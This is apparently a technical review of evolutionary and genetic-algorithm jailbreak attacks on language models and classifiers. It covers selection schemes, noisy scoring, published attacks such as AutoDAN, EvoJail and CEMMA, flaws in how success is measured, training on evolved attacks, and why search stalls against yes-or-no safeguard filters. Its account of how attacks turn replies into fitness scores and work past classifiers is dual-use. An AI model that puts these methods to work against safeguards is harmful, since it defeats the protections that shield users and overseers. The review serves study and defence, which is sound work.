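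Other theorists remain cautious. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) calls the rigorous support for non-elitist algorithms "rather weak". *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (2024) describes the support as mixed, but adds a strong case for non-elitism. On a smooth slope with scattered local optima, comma selection gains little if the optima all stand out by the same fixed height, but plus selection is exponentially slower than comma selection if their heights vary at random.

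### Lucky survivors

So far, every candidate has had one exact score. But the same prompt may succeed against a language model on one attempt and fail on the next, so the program has to estimate a pass rate from a few tests. Elitism keeps the candidate with the best *measured* score, which may be due to luck.

A candidate with a true pass rate of 0.2 has a 0.2^5, or 0.00032, chance of passing all five of its tests. If a search tests 10,000 such candidates, about three will get a perfect score on average. If it also tests ten good candidates with a true pass rate of 0.8, each of those has a 33% chance of a perfect score.

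| True pass rate | Candidates | Chance of passing 5 out of 5 | Expected perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.032% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 32.8% | 3.3 |

About half of the perfect scores belong to poor candidates. No later candidate can beat a perfect score, and a good candidate that passes four of five tests ranks below these poor ones. If the program never retests them, they stay at the top and keep producing children, most of which are just as poor.

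Luck also makes the run look better than it is. Among just 100 candidates, each with a true pass rate of 0.2, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes four or more of its five tests. An evaluator who reports the best score from the search without retesting the winner will overstate how well the attack works.

Under comma selection, a candidate can persist only through copies of itself, so a lucky score soon disappears if the program scores each copy afresh. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-elitist searches performed well under noise.

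A stored score can also go out of date, for example if the developer updates a classifier during the attack. *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied a related difficulty, in which a candidate's score depends partly on the candidate before it. The elitist search almost always got stuck, because it could hold a score from earlier conditions that no new candidate could match. The non-elitist version always reached the best solution eventually.

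### Remedies and their price

The most direct way to correct for lucky survivors is to test them again. In the example, five more tests for each of the six or seven perfect scorers would take about 33 queries, compared with the 50,050 already used. A poor candidate would pass one of the new tests on average, leaving it with about six passes out of ten, while a good one would have about nine. Retesting every survivor in every generation takes far more queries, doubling the total in a population of 64 with 32 survivors and 32 children. Retesting makes the scores more accurate, but it can also lower the best measured score, so the search loses elitism's guarantee.

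A larger population delays takeover only slightly. If the top half survives, increasing the population from 64 to 1,024 candidates raises the takeover time from six generations to ten, and each generation then uses sixteen times as many queries. More candidates can also help against noise, as *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) argues for populations of moderate size.

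Restarts work well when a fair share of runs end on the right peak. If half do, the search needs two runs on average, and ten runs in a row fail about once in 1,000 times. If only one run in 100 does, it needs 100 on average. The program also needs a rule for when to restart, and a stuck search can look just like a slow one. Even with 99 of 100 bits right and no lower peak to trap it, a search has about a 2.5% chance of producing 1,000 children without an improvement. The program can keep the best candidate through a restart by storing it outside the population, as in Rudolph's proof.

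Designers can also change how the search picks parents, but this too can slow the search on easy problems. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) shows this for one rule that is good at avoiding premature convergence. When the task is to match a hidden string, the rule makes a mutation-only search slower than picking parents at random. With 100 bits and a population of 64, the formulas suggest it needs about four times as many queries, if constant factors are equal.

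An archive changes which candidates compete with each other. The designer divides the search space into niches, and the program keeps the best candidate in each. In the example with two hidden strings, the first two bits could define four niches: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The false peak, 01001101, can occupy only the 01 niche. It can't displace anything in the 10 niche, where about two-thirds of the strings are nearer to the true best solution than to the false one. Selection within each niche is still elitist, but no candidate can take over the whole population.

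These methods are called quality-diversity search. They suit safety testing because an evaluator usually wants to find several different weaknesses, and Dong and colleagues list studies that used them to find prompts that cause different kinds of failure. However, the program spreads its queries over many niches, including some that yield nothing useful. The designer also has to choose the niches well. If the example defined niches by the number of ones instead of the first two bits, both hidden strings would fall into the same niche, since each has four ones.

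Noise is a bigger problem for an archive than for a single population, because every niche can keep a poor candidate that scored well by luck. That candidate may then block a better one in a niche that the program rarely visits. Dong and colleagues point to "uncertain" quality-diversity methods, which make archives more reliable when scores are noisy.

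## Published evolutionary attacks and what they achieved

### Image and text classifiers

Researchers were attacking machine-learning models with genetic algorithms well before chatbots became common. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) changed photographs in ways a person would hardly notice, but that led an image classifier to give a wrong label the attacker had chosen beforehand. The classifier returned a score for every label, and a candidate's fitness rose with the score of the chosen label and fell with the scores of the others. The program favoured fitter parents and carried the best image into the next generation unchanged.

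Against a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images tested. ZOO, the leading black-box attack at the time, succeeded on 18, and those successes typically took more than 200 times as many queries. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time and comparing the scores, which is slow for an image with more than 260,000 values.

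But ZOO was easy to beat. Two gradient-estimation methods from about the same time were more efficient, and GenAttack needed only 15% and 25% fewer queries than they did. Much of GenAttack's efficiency came from evolving a small, coarse pattern of changes and stretching it over the full image. With both this shortcut and the automatic adjustment of the mutation rate removed, GenAttack needed about nine times as many queries, far more than either of those two methods.

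GenAttack had a clearer advantage against defences that make gradients useless. When the defender compressed each ImageNet picture before classifying it, GenAttack still succeeded 89% of the time and ZOO never did, although GenAttack made larger changes to the picture than in the main test.

Changes to text are harder to hide because a reader can see every altered word. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) therefore limited their program to near-synonyms that fit the sentence. They mainly attacked a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative and returns its confidence. The program selected parents in proportion to their fitness and always kept the best candidate. It reversed the classifier's label on 97% of reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of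 their answers still matched the original label. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

They also tested a greedy search that replaces words in the same way but works on a single copy of the review. It succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed more words than the genetic algorithm did. This comparison is better evidence for evolutionary search than GenAttack's comparison with ZOO, because the two searches differ only in how they use their candidates. But the genetic algorithm started with 60 variants of each review and the greedy search with one, so some of the gain may come from trying more candidates.

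Both results are now mainly of historical interest. The targets were small, single-task networks, and the attacker saw a score after every query. When researchers used genetic algorithms to attack chatbots in 2023, they had to find a substitute for those scores.

### Turning a reply into a score

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, searched for a universal jailbreak, a string to be added to each request. They measured how closely each reply resembled the opening phrase of a compliant answer, using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. This produces a graded score even when the target refuses, because one refusal can resemble the phrase more than another. Their program picked parents by tournaments of two and kept the top fifth of the population.

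Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, instead used the probability that the target model assigned to a compliant opening. An attacker who sees only replies cannot compute this, so AutoDAN is not a fully black-box attack. It starts from jailbreaks written by people, keeps a fixed share of the best prompts in each generation, and picks parents with a formula called softmax. If P(i) is the probability of the compliant opening under candidate i, the candidate's fitness is the logarithm of P(i). Softmax raises e to the power of each fitness and divides by the total:

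share of candidate i = e^(log P(i)) / [e^(log P(1)) + … + e^(log P(n))] = P(i) / [P(1) + … + P(n)]

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so candidates are selected in proportion to the probabilities themselves. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.010, 0.002 and 0.0005 would produce 80%, 16% and 4% of the offspring. The probabilities of a whole phrase can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so a single candidate can produce most of the offspring.

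Liu and colleagues found that a plain genetic algorithm soon stopped improving, which they attributed to a local optimum. Their final version also scores individual words by the fitness of the prompts that contain them, and swaps high-scoring words into other prompts. This version kept improving even though it also picks parents by softmax, so strong selection pressure alone does not explain the stall. They argue that a search cannot reach most possible wordings if it only recombines whole sentences.

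*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) returned to scoring the text of the reply. Its dataset pairs each harmful request with an example of a compliant answer. Fitness is the reply's similarity to that answer minus its similarity to a standard refusal, and any reply containing a refusal phrase gets the lowest possible score. The program selects candidates by tournament and keeps the best ones.

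Other studies have a second language model judge the replies. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, describe CEMMA, a system for testing and retraining models that accept both pictures and text. It evolves the text and leaves the picture unchanged. The judge grades each reply on a scale from refusal to full compliance, and the highest-graded successful prompts become parents. Shi and colleagues call these parents an elite set, but the method is truncation selection without elitism, because the parents' offspring replace the entire population.

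Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Jailbreaks*, present EvoJail, which searches for ways to disguise a request. It aims for a high success rate, according to a judge model, and a fluent reply. Often one candidate is better on one goal and worse on the other, so neither is better overall. To choose which candidates survive, EvoJail pools parents and children and gives priority to those that no other candidate beats on both goals.

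In a separate line of work, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) used a diversity archive to collect varied attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a version that can store several prompts in each niche of the archive. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it averaged 81.1% success across twelve models, 3.9% ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN. It took 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo, but it was faster because it needs no warm-up phase, so the time saved is little evidence of how well its selection rule works.

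The table summarizes the other five studies.

| Study | Feedback | Selection | Target models | Reported result | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapid and colleagues | Similarity to a compliant opening | Tournaments, top fifth kept | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B | 91–98% and 96–100% (no attack: 0.6% and 16.3%) | Fixed phrases |
| Liu and colleagues | Probability of a compliant opening | Softmax, top share kept | Llama 2 and other open and commercial models | 60% stronger than the baseline attack | Search stops when refusal phrases disappear |
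| Anifer and colleagues | Similarity to a harmful answer, less similarity to a refusal | Tournaments, best kept | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8% and 91.6% (no attack: 6.0% and 92.9%) | The fitness score |
| Hong and colleagues | Judge model, fluency of the reply | Best trade-offs kept | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano | Best combined score in 15 of 18 tests against six other attacks | Judge model |
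| Shi and colleagues | Judge model | Best successes become parents, none kept | Qwen-VL-Plus | 57–79% (starting prompts: 39%) | Judge model |

### What counts as a success

The highest success rates in the table come from the crudest test. Lapid and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply began with the expected phrase and contained no refusal from a short list. They had also told the model to begin with that phrase whenever it knew the answer, so the test partly measured whether the model followed a formatting instruction. A reply could pass without containing anything harmful, and one of their printed examples of a successful attack gives advice on controlling garden pests.

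The baselines also look odd. Without any attack, Llama 2 passed the phrase test on 16.3% of requests and Vicuna on only 0.6%. One would expect Llama 2 to comply less often, because it had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models to refuse, while Vicuna had only learned from users' conversations with a chatbot. The test may therefore have been picking up differences in how the two models begin their answers.

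Lapid and colleagues' attack succeeded on nearly 100% of requests against Llama 2. Three years later, Anifer and colleagues used a similar search against Llama 3.2 and succeeded on about 18%. The newer model may be harder to attack, the later study's stricter test may have removed false successes, or both. Because both the model and the test changed, comparing the two studies doesn't show which explanation is correct.

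For the 18% figure, Anifer and colleagues counted a reply as a jailbreak if its fitness score was at least 0.6, so they graded the search by the same measure it was trying to maximize. Any flaw in that measure would help the search and inflate the result. They also tested each string on all 520 requests in the dataset, including those the search had used. Lapid and colleagues avoided this overlap by setting aside 30% of their requests for the final test. Their strings did work on unseen requests, at least by the phrase test.

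A judge model can assess the content of a reply, but it also makes mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that such judges can favour an answer because it is longer or because of its position. They also found that the judge had to check relevance, because repeated rewriting can move a prompt away from the original request, and a reply to the altered prompt may look like a success. Their judge therefore receives only the reply and the intended subject, and gives off-topic replies a separate score.

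EvoJail uses DeepSeek-V3 both to design the attacks and to judge the results. Shi and colleagues use Qwen3-Max as the judge and as one of five models that rewrite prompts. A model might be lenient towards replies to its own prompts, but Shi and colleagues' results show no clear sign of this. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, GPT-5's prompts scored higher than Qwen3-Max's own, at 78.6% against 75.9% on one set of requests and 78.6% against 74.1% on the other.

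Hong and colleagues compare attacks mainly by hypervolume, which combines success rate and fluency in one number. An attack with a success rate of 0.8 and a fluency of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 covers a rectangle with an area of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A second attack with a success rate of 0.5 and a fluency of 0.9 adds a strip of 0.5 × 0.2, raising the total to 0.66. A method therefore scores higher if it offers several different trade-offs. Hypervolume doesn't show how often an attack worked, since a success rate of 0.7 with a fluency of 0.8 would also give 0.56. EvoJail's wins in 15 of 18 tests show that it handled both goals well together, but they don't establish that it had the highest success rate.

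### Whether selection helped

A high success rate doesn't show that evolution was responsible for it. The most direct test would be to run the same program twice with the same starting prompts, mutations, judge and number of queries, but choose the survivors at random in one of the runs, so that any difference would come from selection.

Lapid et al. and Anifer et al. compared their attacks only with the unaltered requests. This shows that the final strings changed the model's behaviour, but not that a search was needed to find them. Some random strings might do nearly as well, and the best of many would do better still. In Lapid et al.'s tests, tripling the population tripled the number of queries but made no clear difference to the success rate. The rate was already close to the maximum with the smallest population, so larger ones had little room to improve on it.

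Anifer and colleagues varied the selection pressure. Moving from tournaments of two to tournaments of three raised the success rate against Llama 3.2 from 14.6% to 17.0%, or about 12 more successes in 520 requests. This could easily be chance, since there is no measure of how much the results vary from run to run. The starting material mattered more. Attacks that started from meaningful sentences succeeded 19.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for those that started from meaningless strings. Against Qwen2.5, the evolved strings did slightly worse than no attack, but that model was a poor test of any jailbreak because it complied with 93% of the plain requests.

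Although CEMMA starts from working jailbreaks instead of plain requests, its rise from 39% to as much as 79% is not necessarily stronger evidence, because selection can raise a population's success rate without improving a single prompt. Shi and colleagues started with three families of jailbreaks, one of them much stronger than the others. Suppose that the strong family succeeds 90% of the time, the other two each succeed 15% of the time, and all three are equally common, so the average is 40%. If the program keeps only the prompts that succeeded and copies them, the strong family makes up 75% of the next generation, and the average rises to 71% even though each family is only as effective as before.

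The reported rates are also the highest reached during each run, which biases them upward. If each generation had 60 candidates and the true success rate stayed at 60%, the best of five generations would overstate that rate by about seven percentage points on average.

Shi and colleagues' results for each family are more informative, because a change in the mix cannot raise them. When the program used only mutation, overall success rose briefly and then levelled off, and it stayed relatively low for the two weaker families. Those families improved substantially when the program could also transfer the structure of a successful prompt to a failed one, or apply the difference between a success and a failure to a third prompt. When Shi and colleagues evolved each family separately, the weaker ones gained little. These results are good evidence that borrowing from stronger prompts helps, but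 weaker evidence that repeated selection does, because combining the best starting prompts once might give much of the same benefit.

EvoJail's comparison with other attacks is uneven because EvoJail adapted to each target over 20 generations, while the other attacks ran with their default settings. The strongest of these, CodeAttack, is a fixed method designed by people, yet it beat EvoJail in three of the six tests on GPT-4.1 Nano and in both tests on that model with requests that EvoJail had not seen. In the tests with unseen requests, Hong and colleagues combined several evolved strategies and took the best reply to each request. Against Llama 2, EvoJail needed at least 14 strategies to beat one of the older attacks on both goals. Adding strategies cannot make the best reply worse, but each one requires more queries.

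Alzantot and colleagues' 2018 greedy search and CEMMA's comparison of different kinds of change are the most useful controls in this group, but neither varies selection alone. The studies show that automated searches can find jailbreaks against some models, but not how much evolution contributes.

### Why the success rates do not carry over to classifiers

Most of the language models in the table have eight billion parameters or fewer, and Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. More importantly, these attacks mainly target the model's own refusal training. If a safeguard classifier blocks the exchange, the search has no reply to grade.

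Alzantot and colleagues report that, against ImageNet classifiers, an attack with access to only part of the output took about 72 times as many queries on average as their own attack, GenAttack. This suggests that detailed feedback, such as scores, may account for much of a search's efficiency. But the ratio comes from images and compares two different attack methods, so it doesn't show how many more queries a text attack would need with less detailed feedback.

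CEMMA depends heavily on early successes because it uses only prompts that have already succeeded as parents. Finding such parents is easy when 39% of the starting prompts work. If none succeeds, the program discards the generation and draws new starting prompts. Against a classifier that flagged every starting prompt, it would keep restarting and never improve any of them. UK AISI got past such classifiers in 2026, but needed a different source of guidance.

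### Training on evolved attacks

Developers can also train a model on the attacks a search finds, to make it more resistant. In the first attempt, Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 altered film reviews, added them to the classifier's training data and trained it again from scratch. The new classifier classified nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no more resistant to fresh attacks. It had apparently learned the particular examples without learning to handle the kind of change they contained.

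Later results are more encouraging. Samvelyan and colleagues report that further training on the attacks in their archive made language models more resistant without reducing their general performance. CEMMA repeats this process in rounds. In each round, it attacks the model, pairs each successful prompt with a safe reply, and trains the model on these pairs along with harmless conversations. It then attacks the updated model to find the weaknesses that remain.

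Shi and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads pictures and text, on attacks not in the training data and on harmless requests. They also combined each version with AdaShield, which adds a defensive instruction to the model's prompt.

| Version of the model | Unfamiliar attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
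|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 7.7% | 0% |
| Trained on evolved attacks | 2.5% | 0% |
| Original with AdaShield | 2.5% | 20% |
| Trained on fixed attacks, with AdaShield | 1.25% | 40% |
| Trained on evolved attacks, with AdaShield | 1.25% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on attacks of any kind. The attack success rate fell further with training on evolved attacks, from 7.7% to 2.5%, but these percentages are consistent with six successes in 78 attacks and two in 79, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on refusals is more convincing. When combined with AdaShield, both trained versions stopped the same share of attacks, but the one trained on evolved attacks refused far fewer harmless requests. If the test used 40 harmless requests, as the percentages suggest, that version refused three and the other refused 16.

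The results for a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, were mixed. Training with evolved attacks reduced the success rate of one familiar attack family to 10%, compared with 50% under fixed training. On VLGuard, an outside collection of unsafe requests, the share of requests that got harmful answers fell only from 39.5% to 34.2%.

These tests used fixed collections of attacks. A model can do well on a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker who adapts to the model, as Nasr and colleagues found for other defences. A stronger test would run a new search, with a different attacking model and a different judge, against the final version of the defended model. More rounds of training might help, but Shi and colleagues warn that prompts drift further from their original meaning as the program keeps rewriting them, which could make later training examples less useful.

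The same approach can be applied to separate safeguards. Dong and colleagues describe systems in which new jailbreaks guide updates to the guardrails, and those updates change which attacks still work. A developer has an advantage over an outside attacker in such a loop because the developer can read the classifier's internal score for every candidate instead of relying on a flag.

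## Why the search stalls on a yes-or-no filter

### A population of ties

The simplest fitness function an attacker can build from one-bit feedback scores a candidate 1 if it passes the safeguard classifier and 0 if the classifier flags it. When the classifier is strong, every candidate in the starting population usually scores 0. UK AISI points out that the attacker then can't tell whether a change has made a candidate slightly better. The version of its paper listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, describes this as the core difficulty in attacking robust real-world defences.

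The table shows what the attacker loses with a yes-or-no filter. It lists the six parents and children from the earlier search for the hidden string 10110010 and adds the score each would get from a filter that passes only that string.

| Candidate | Bits right | One-bit score |
|---|---|---|
| 10111010 | 7 | 0 |
| 10010010 | 7 | 0 |
| 10011010 | 6 | 0 |
| 00110111 | 5 | 0 |
| 11111011 | 5 | 0 |
| 00010111 | 4 | 0 |

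If the program can count correct bits, it keeps the top three. If it gets only the one-bit scores, all six tie and it has to pick three survivors at random. It then has a one-in-20 chance of picking the same three, and a one-in-five chance of discarding both candidates that are one bit from the answer.

When the filter flags every candidate, they all score zero, and no selection rule can tell them apart. Proportional selection can't compute its shares because the total fitness is zero. Elitism has no basis for choosing which candidates to keep because they are all tied for best. If the program breaks ties in favour of parents, a flagged child can't replace a flagged parent, and the population stops changing.

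Random survival also makes the candidates more alike. Suppose a program with 64 candidates keeps a random half each generation and copies every survivor once. After about 120 generations on average, all 64 candidates descend from a single ancestor that was no better than the others. Biologists call this genetic drift. Mutation keeps adding small differences, so the candidates move through the search space as a loose cluster with no consistent direction, and each generation still uses a full set of queries.

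### How much selection can add

In 1970, George Price published an equation that relates the change in a population's average to a covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together. UK AISI applies a version of it to truncation selection in a derivation of a few lines.

Let f(a) be the fitness of candidate a, r(a) its share of the pool of parents and children, and w(a) its chance of surviving. The average of w over the pool is the share of the pool that the program keeps, written α. After selection,

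new share of a = r(a) × w(a) / α

Dividing by α makes the new shares add up to 1. The average fitness after selection is then the pool's average of f × w, divided by α. Subtracting the average fitness before selection gives the gain:

gain = average(f × w) / α − average(f)

= [average(f × w) − average(f) × average(w)] / α

= Cov(f, w) / α

The second line follows because the average of w is α. The expression in square brackets is the covariance of fitness and survival, which is positive when fitter candidates are more likely to survive.

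In the bit-count example, the six candidates have an average fitness of 5.67. The program keeps half of them, so α is 0.5. The average of f × w is (7 + 7 + 6)/6, or 3.33, and the covariance is 3.33 − 5.67 × 0.5, or 0.5. Dividing the covariance by α gives a gain of 1, which matches the rise in the average from 5.67 to 6.67.

The three parents averaged 6, so the population improved by only 0.67. Adding the children lowered the average by 0.33, and selection then raised it by 1. The institute's analysis splits the change in every generation into these two effects. Mutation can raise or lower the average, but selection never lowers it when the program ranks by exact scores.

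With one-bit scores, f is 0 for all six candidates. A quantity that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything, so selection adds nothing. Stronger selection doesn't help either. The covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the fitness multiplied by that of the survival chances, which limits the gain to

standard deviation of fitness × √[(1 − α)/α]

If the program keeps half of the pool, selection can raise the average score by at most one standard deviation per generation. If it keeps a tenth, the limit rises to three standard deviations. Both limits are zero when the filter gives every candidate the same score, because the standard deviation is then zero.

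### Doubling from one in a million

Now suppose that a small share s of the pool passes the filter. As long as s is less than α, every successful candidate survives and the flagged ones compete at random for the remaining places. The average of f × w is then s, the covariance is s × (1 − α), and

gain = s × (1 − α)/α

With half of the pool surviving, the gain equals s, so selection doubles the successful share. If the children of successful candidates also pass, a share of one in a million grows as follows:

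| Generation | Successful share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.0032% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 52% |
| 20 | 100% |

Successes spread more slowly if mutation often makes a successful parent's child fail. Suppose parents and children each make up half of the pool, and a child of a successful parent passes only if it is an exact copy, which happens 37% of the time. The share of successes then grows by 37% per generation instead of doubling, and takeover takes about 44 generations.

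An infinite population doesn't stall, because it contains every possible string and so always has a success to copy. The gain doubles every generation, so even if only one string in 2^100 passes, 100 generations are enough to fill the population with successes. This counts against the institute's argument that plain search comes close to a random walk because the gain stays tiny for most of the run.

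A real population is finite, and the institute notes that it will probably start with no successes. If s is exactly zero, the gain is also zero, because there are no successes to double. How often this happens depends on how many candidates get past the filter. The table assumes 64 candidates that pass or fail independently.

| Chance that one candidate passes | Chance that at least one of 64 passes | Average queries to the first success |
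|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 1,000,000 |

If each child has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a program that tests 32 children per generation needs an average of 31,250 generations to find its first success. Copies of that success could then fill a population of 64 in six generations.

Under one-bit feedback, selection starts to work only once an input passes. By then, an attacker who wanted just one passing input has already found it.

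Selection could still help someone looking for a universal jailbreak, who might test each candidate on ten requests and count how many pass. Scores then range from 0 to 10, but they all tie at zero if the filter flags every request for every candidate. UK AISI found that most questions in its target settings were too difficult to give any positive signal this way.

The term "one-bit feedback" also overstates how much the attacker learns. An answer carries a full bit of information only if the attacker considers both answers equally likely. If one candidate in a million passes, the attacker can almost always predict "flagged", so each answer carries only about 0.00002 bits on average, and it takes about 47,000 answers to gain one bit.

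### Counting bits and finding one exact string

Theorists use two standard problems to show how much a graded score helps the search. In OneMax, fitness is the number of correct bits. In Needle, one string scores 1 and all others score 0.

A simple search on OneMax with 100 bits holds one candidate, flips each bit with probability 1/100 to make a child, and keeps the child if it is at least as good. About one child in 270 corrects a particular wrong bit and changes nothing else. With k bits wrong, correcting any one of them is an improvement, so the wait is about 270/k children. A random starting string has about 50 wrong bits, and adding up the waits from k = 50 down to k = 1 gives roughly 1,200 queries. The general formula for strings of n bits is about e × n × ln n, which gives 1,250.

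On Needle, the same program accepts every child until it finds the target, because all the scores tie. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) credits Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer (1999) with working out precise running times for both problems. They described the second as optimization without selection, which is equivalent to searching for a needle.

| Problem and method, 100 bits | Approximate queries on average |
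|---|---|
| OneMax, mutation and selection | 1,250 |
| Needle, trying every string once in random order | 6 × 10^29 |
| Needle, random guessing with repeats | 1.3 × 10^30, or 2^100 |
| Needle, mutation that accepts ties | 2 × 10^30 |
| Needle, mutation that rejects ties, starting with 50 wrong bits | 2 × 10^100 |

At a million queries per second, 2^100 queries would take about 40 quadrillion years. Mutation is slower than guessing here because 37% of the children are copies of a string the program has just tested. If the program rejects ties, it stays at its starting string until one child corrects all 50 wrong bits.

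A safeguard classifier is probably easier than Needle, since many inputs might get past it. UK AISI expects successful attacks to be extremely sparse, perhaps exponentially so in the length of the text the search controls, but this is an assumption. If one candidate in a million passes, guessing takes about a million queries, however long the text is. Needle shows how bad the search can get when selection has no information. The difficulty for a particular classifier depends on how rare successes are and where they lie.

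### Plateaus that a search can cross

Needle is almost entirely a plateau, a region where all candidates have the same fitness. Smaller plateaus are common in ordinary problems, and a search may cross them by drifting. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes large plateaus as a challenge for most evolutionary algorithms and notes that theorists have many strong tools for analysing steady progress but know much less about analysing plateaus.

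*On Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau* (2020) considers problems in which every string within r bits of the target has the same, second-best score. It cites a formula for a search that holds one candidate:

expected queries ≈ n^r / (r! × P)

P is the probability that a mutation flips at least one bit and at most r. For 100 bits, the formula gives:

| Radius of the plateau | Expected queries |
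|---|---|
| 1 bit | 270 |
| 2 bits | 9,000 |
| 3 bits | 270,000 |
| 5 bits | 130 million |

The term n^r/r! is close to the number of strings on the plateau. The search therefore takes somewhat longer than testing each of those strings once, and the scores do not help it find the target once it is on the plateau. A plateau is still easier than a valley. In the earlier example of a jump function with a gap of three bits, an elitist search needed about 2.65 million children, ten times as many as on a plateau of radius three, because it could not keep any of the strings in between.

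The formula is accurate only for small plateaus in long strings. Eremeev's *On Runtime of Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau* likewise keeps the radius constant while string length grows without limit. Neither analysis describes a plateau that covers nearly the whole search space.

The shape of a plateau matters as well as its size. Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, compared two versions of a search that holds one candidate. One accepts a child that ties with its parent, and the other requires a strict improvement. They constructed one problem that the first version solves in polynomial time while the second needs exponential time, and another where the reverse holds. Accepting ties lets a search drift across a plateau, but can also let it drift away from a good position.

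They also proved that the version that accepts ties can follow a path of constant fitness in polynomial time if the path has polynomial length. Suppose a flat path has 100 steps, each changing one bit, and every string off the path scores lower. The search rejects any child that leaves the path, so it can only move forwards or backwards. A random walk takes about 100², or 10,000, moves to cross the path. About one child in 135 makes a move, so the crossing takes about 1.35 million queries, compared with about 10^30 for Needle.

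This result limits what the Price identity can prove. Fitness doesn't rise anywhere along the flat path, so the gain in each generation is zero, yet the search reaches the end. Jansen and Wegener conclude that local measures such as quality gain, the expected improvement in one step, do not describe how an algorithm behaves over a whole run. A gain of zero shows that selection isn't raising average fitness now, but to show that the search will fail, we also need to know that drift is unlikely to lead anywhere useful.

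Drift works on the flat path because lower scores on either side keep the search on it. When a filter flags every candidate, text that is close to passing gets the same score as text that is far from it, so nothing stops the search from drifting away from the closer text.

### Why label-only attacks on images can make progress

Attackers of image classifiers have dealt with one-bit feedback for years. In a decision-based attack, the classifier returns only a label, such as "cat", with no confidence score. The attacker wants a picture that gets the wrong label but looks almost the same as the original. The label shows whether the picture was misclassified, and the attacker can measure its distance from the original without a query.

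Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, combine the two in one score, which their evolutionary search tries to make as small as possible:

score = distance from the original + penalty

The penalty is zero if the classifier gives a wrong label and very large otherwise. Take three altered pictures and a penalty of 1,000:

| Picture | Distance | Label | Score |
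|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | wrong | 40 |
| B | 25 | wrong | 25 |
| C | 10 | correct | 1,010 |

When the classifier gives two pictures the same wrong label, the search can still rank the one closer to the original higher. It can then keep making small changes to that picture and accept those that bring it even closer while the label stays wrong. Almost every generation contains pictures with different scores, so selection can favor some over others.

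*RLGPA* (2026) describes several ways of using this advantage. The Boundary Attack walks at random along the border between right and wrong labels, and other methods build a continuous score from the distance to that border. Sparse attacks try to change as few pixels as possible, so they can use the number of changed pixels as the score instead. SparseEvo, an evolutionary sparse attack, evolves the choice of which pixels to change and performs strongly against two main types of image classifier while seeing only their labels. Evolutionary search can therefore work with one-bit feedback if the attacker has another source of graded scores.

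These methods still need a first picture with the wrong label. Duwe and colleagues warn that if every picture in the population has the correct label, they all get the same penalty, so the penalty can't separate them. If the penalty is finite, the remaining term favours pictures nearer to the original and pulls the search back towards the correct label. Duwe and colleagues therefore make the random changes larger in every generation until at least one picture in a population of 23 gets a wrong label, and only then let selection guide the search. They report a success rate of 100%.

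In image attacks, getting a wrong label is easy when any amount of distortion is allowed, and the rest of the attack reduces that distortion. Against a safeguard classifier, the hard part is getting a first candidate past the filter. Distance from the original input, which guides image attacks, becomes useful only after a candidate has passed.

### Evidence from a real classifier

The main experimental evidence comes from a test in which UK AISI used GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, as a classifier instructed to answer only "block" or "allow". The baseline, which drew random candidates and recorded the best one, did not converge within the experiment, but UK AISI's own method did. UK AISI reports that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers.

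Its theoretical analysis cites the same comparison as evidence that optimizing the flag directly makes extremely slow progress. But the baseline drew each candidate without learning from earlier ones, so its failure shows that random guessing was too slow, not that an evolutionary search would have stalled. A better control would run the institute's evolutionary program with the plain flag as its fitness. The theory predicts that this would do about as well as chance until the first success, which is plausible, but the published comparison doesn't test it.

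A failure within a fixed number of queries also doesn't rule out rare successes. If 30,000 independent random candidates all failed, for example, the success rate would probably be below one in 10,000. A patient attacker could still find a success if the rate were one in 20,000, but not if it were one in 20 trillion.

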